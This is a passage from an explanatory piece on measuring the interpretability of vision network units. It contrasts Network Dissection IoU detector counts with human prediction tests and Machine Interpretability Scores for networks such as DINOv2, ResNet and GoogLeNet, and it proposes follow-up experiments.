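People were most confident that they understood DINOv2's features, but they were worst at predicting where those features were active. Their descriptions of these features also agreed with one another the least. Confidence is therefore poor evidence that someone understands a feature.

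In the earlier comparison by Dorszewski and colleagues, DINOv2's units matched their assigned words better than those of three other transformers. The two results don't directly conflict, because one concerns single units and whole pictures, and the other concerns learned features and locations. But they show that a network can rank first on a measure of alignment and last on a test of human prediction.

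Colin and colleagues write that Network Dissection "conflates concept alignment with interpretability" and that the two need not coincide. Their evidence concerns a different kind of alignment, which is how closely the similarities between pictures in a network match the similarities people see. Networks that matched people on broad similarities, such as between animals and plants, tended to have higher click scores, while matching people on fine distinctions made no clear difference.

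They also ran a more relevant test, training a linear probe on each network to outline objects in ADE20K. The probe's accuracy had no significant correlation with the click scores. But six networks are too few to rule out a relationship, and the probe could combine all the units in a layer, whereas IoU scores each unit separately.

### Opposite rankings of networks

Detector counts and prediction tests rank three older networks in opposite orders. ResNet has the most unique detectors, followed by VGG and then GoogLeNet. GoogLeNet has the highest Machine Interpretability Score of all 835 networks, and VGG-16 scores higher than ResNet-50 (0.893 versus 0.874).

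This doesn't show that IoU is a poor guide to which units people understand. The detector count covers only the last convolutional layer and tends to be higher for wide layers, while the machine score is an average over units from nearly all layers. A network could therefore have many unique detectors even if its typical unit is hard to predict. The two measures also use different versions of ResNet, since the detector count is for one with 152 layers.

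A direct test would compare the two measures unit by unit. The human responses from 2023 are public, so researchers could calculate the best IoU with Broden's concepts for each convolutional unit in that dataset and correlate it with the share of correct predictions. No published study appears to have done this. The two kinds of error suggest the correlation would be imperfect, because people can predict some units that Broden has no label for, and a unit can pass the cutoff even when most of its activity is unrelated to its label.

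Such a correlation still wouldn't show whether the labels help people. In the prediction experiments, participants learned about each unit from pictures, not from its label. Researchers could give one group only the unit's label, such as "lamp", another only the example pictures and a third neither, then ask everyone which new pictures activate the unit. If the group given the label did no better than the group given neither, the label would not have helped them understand the unit, however high the unit's IoU.
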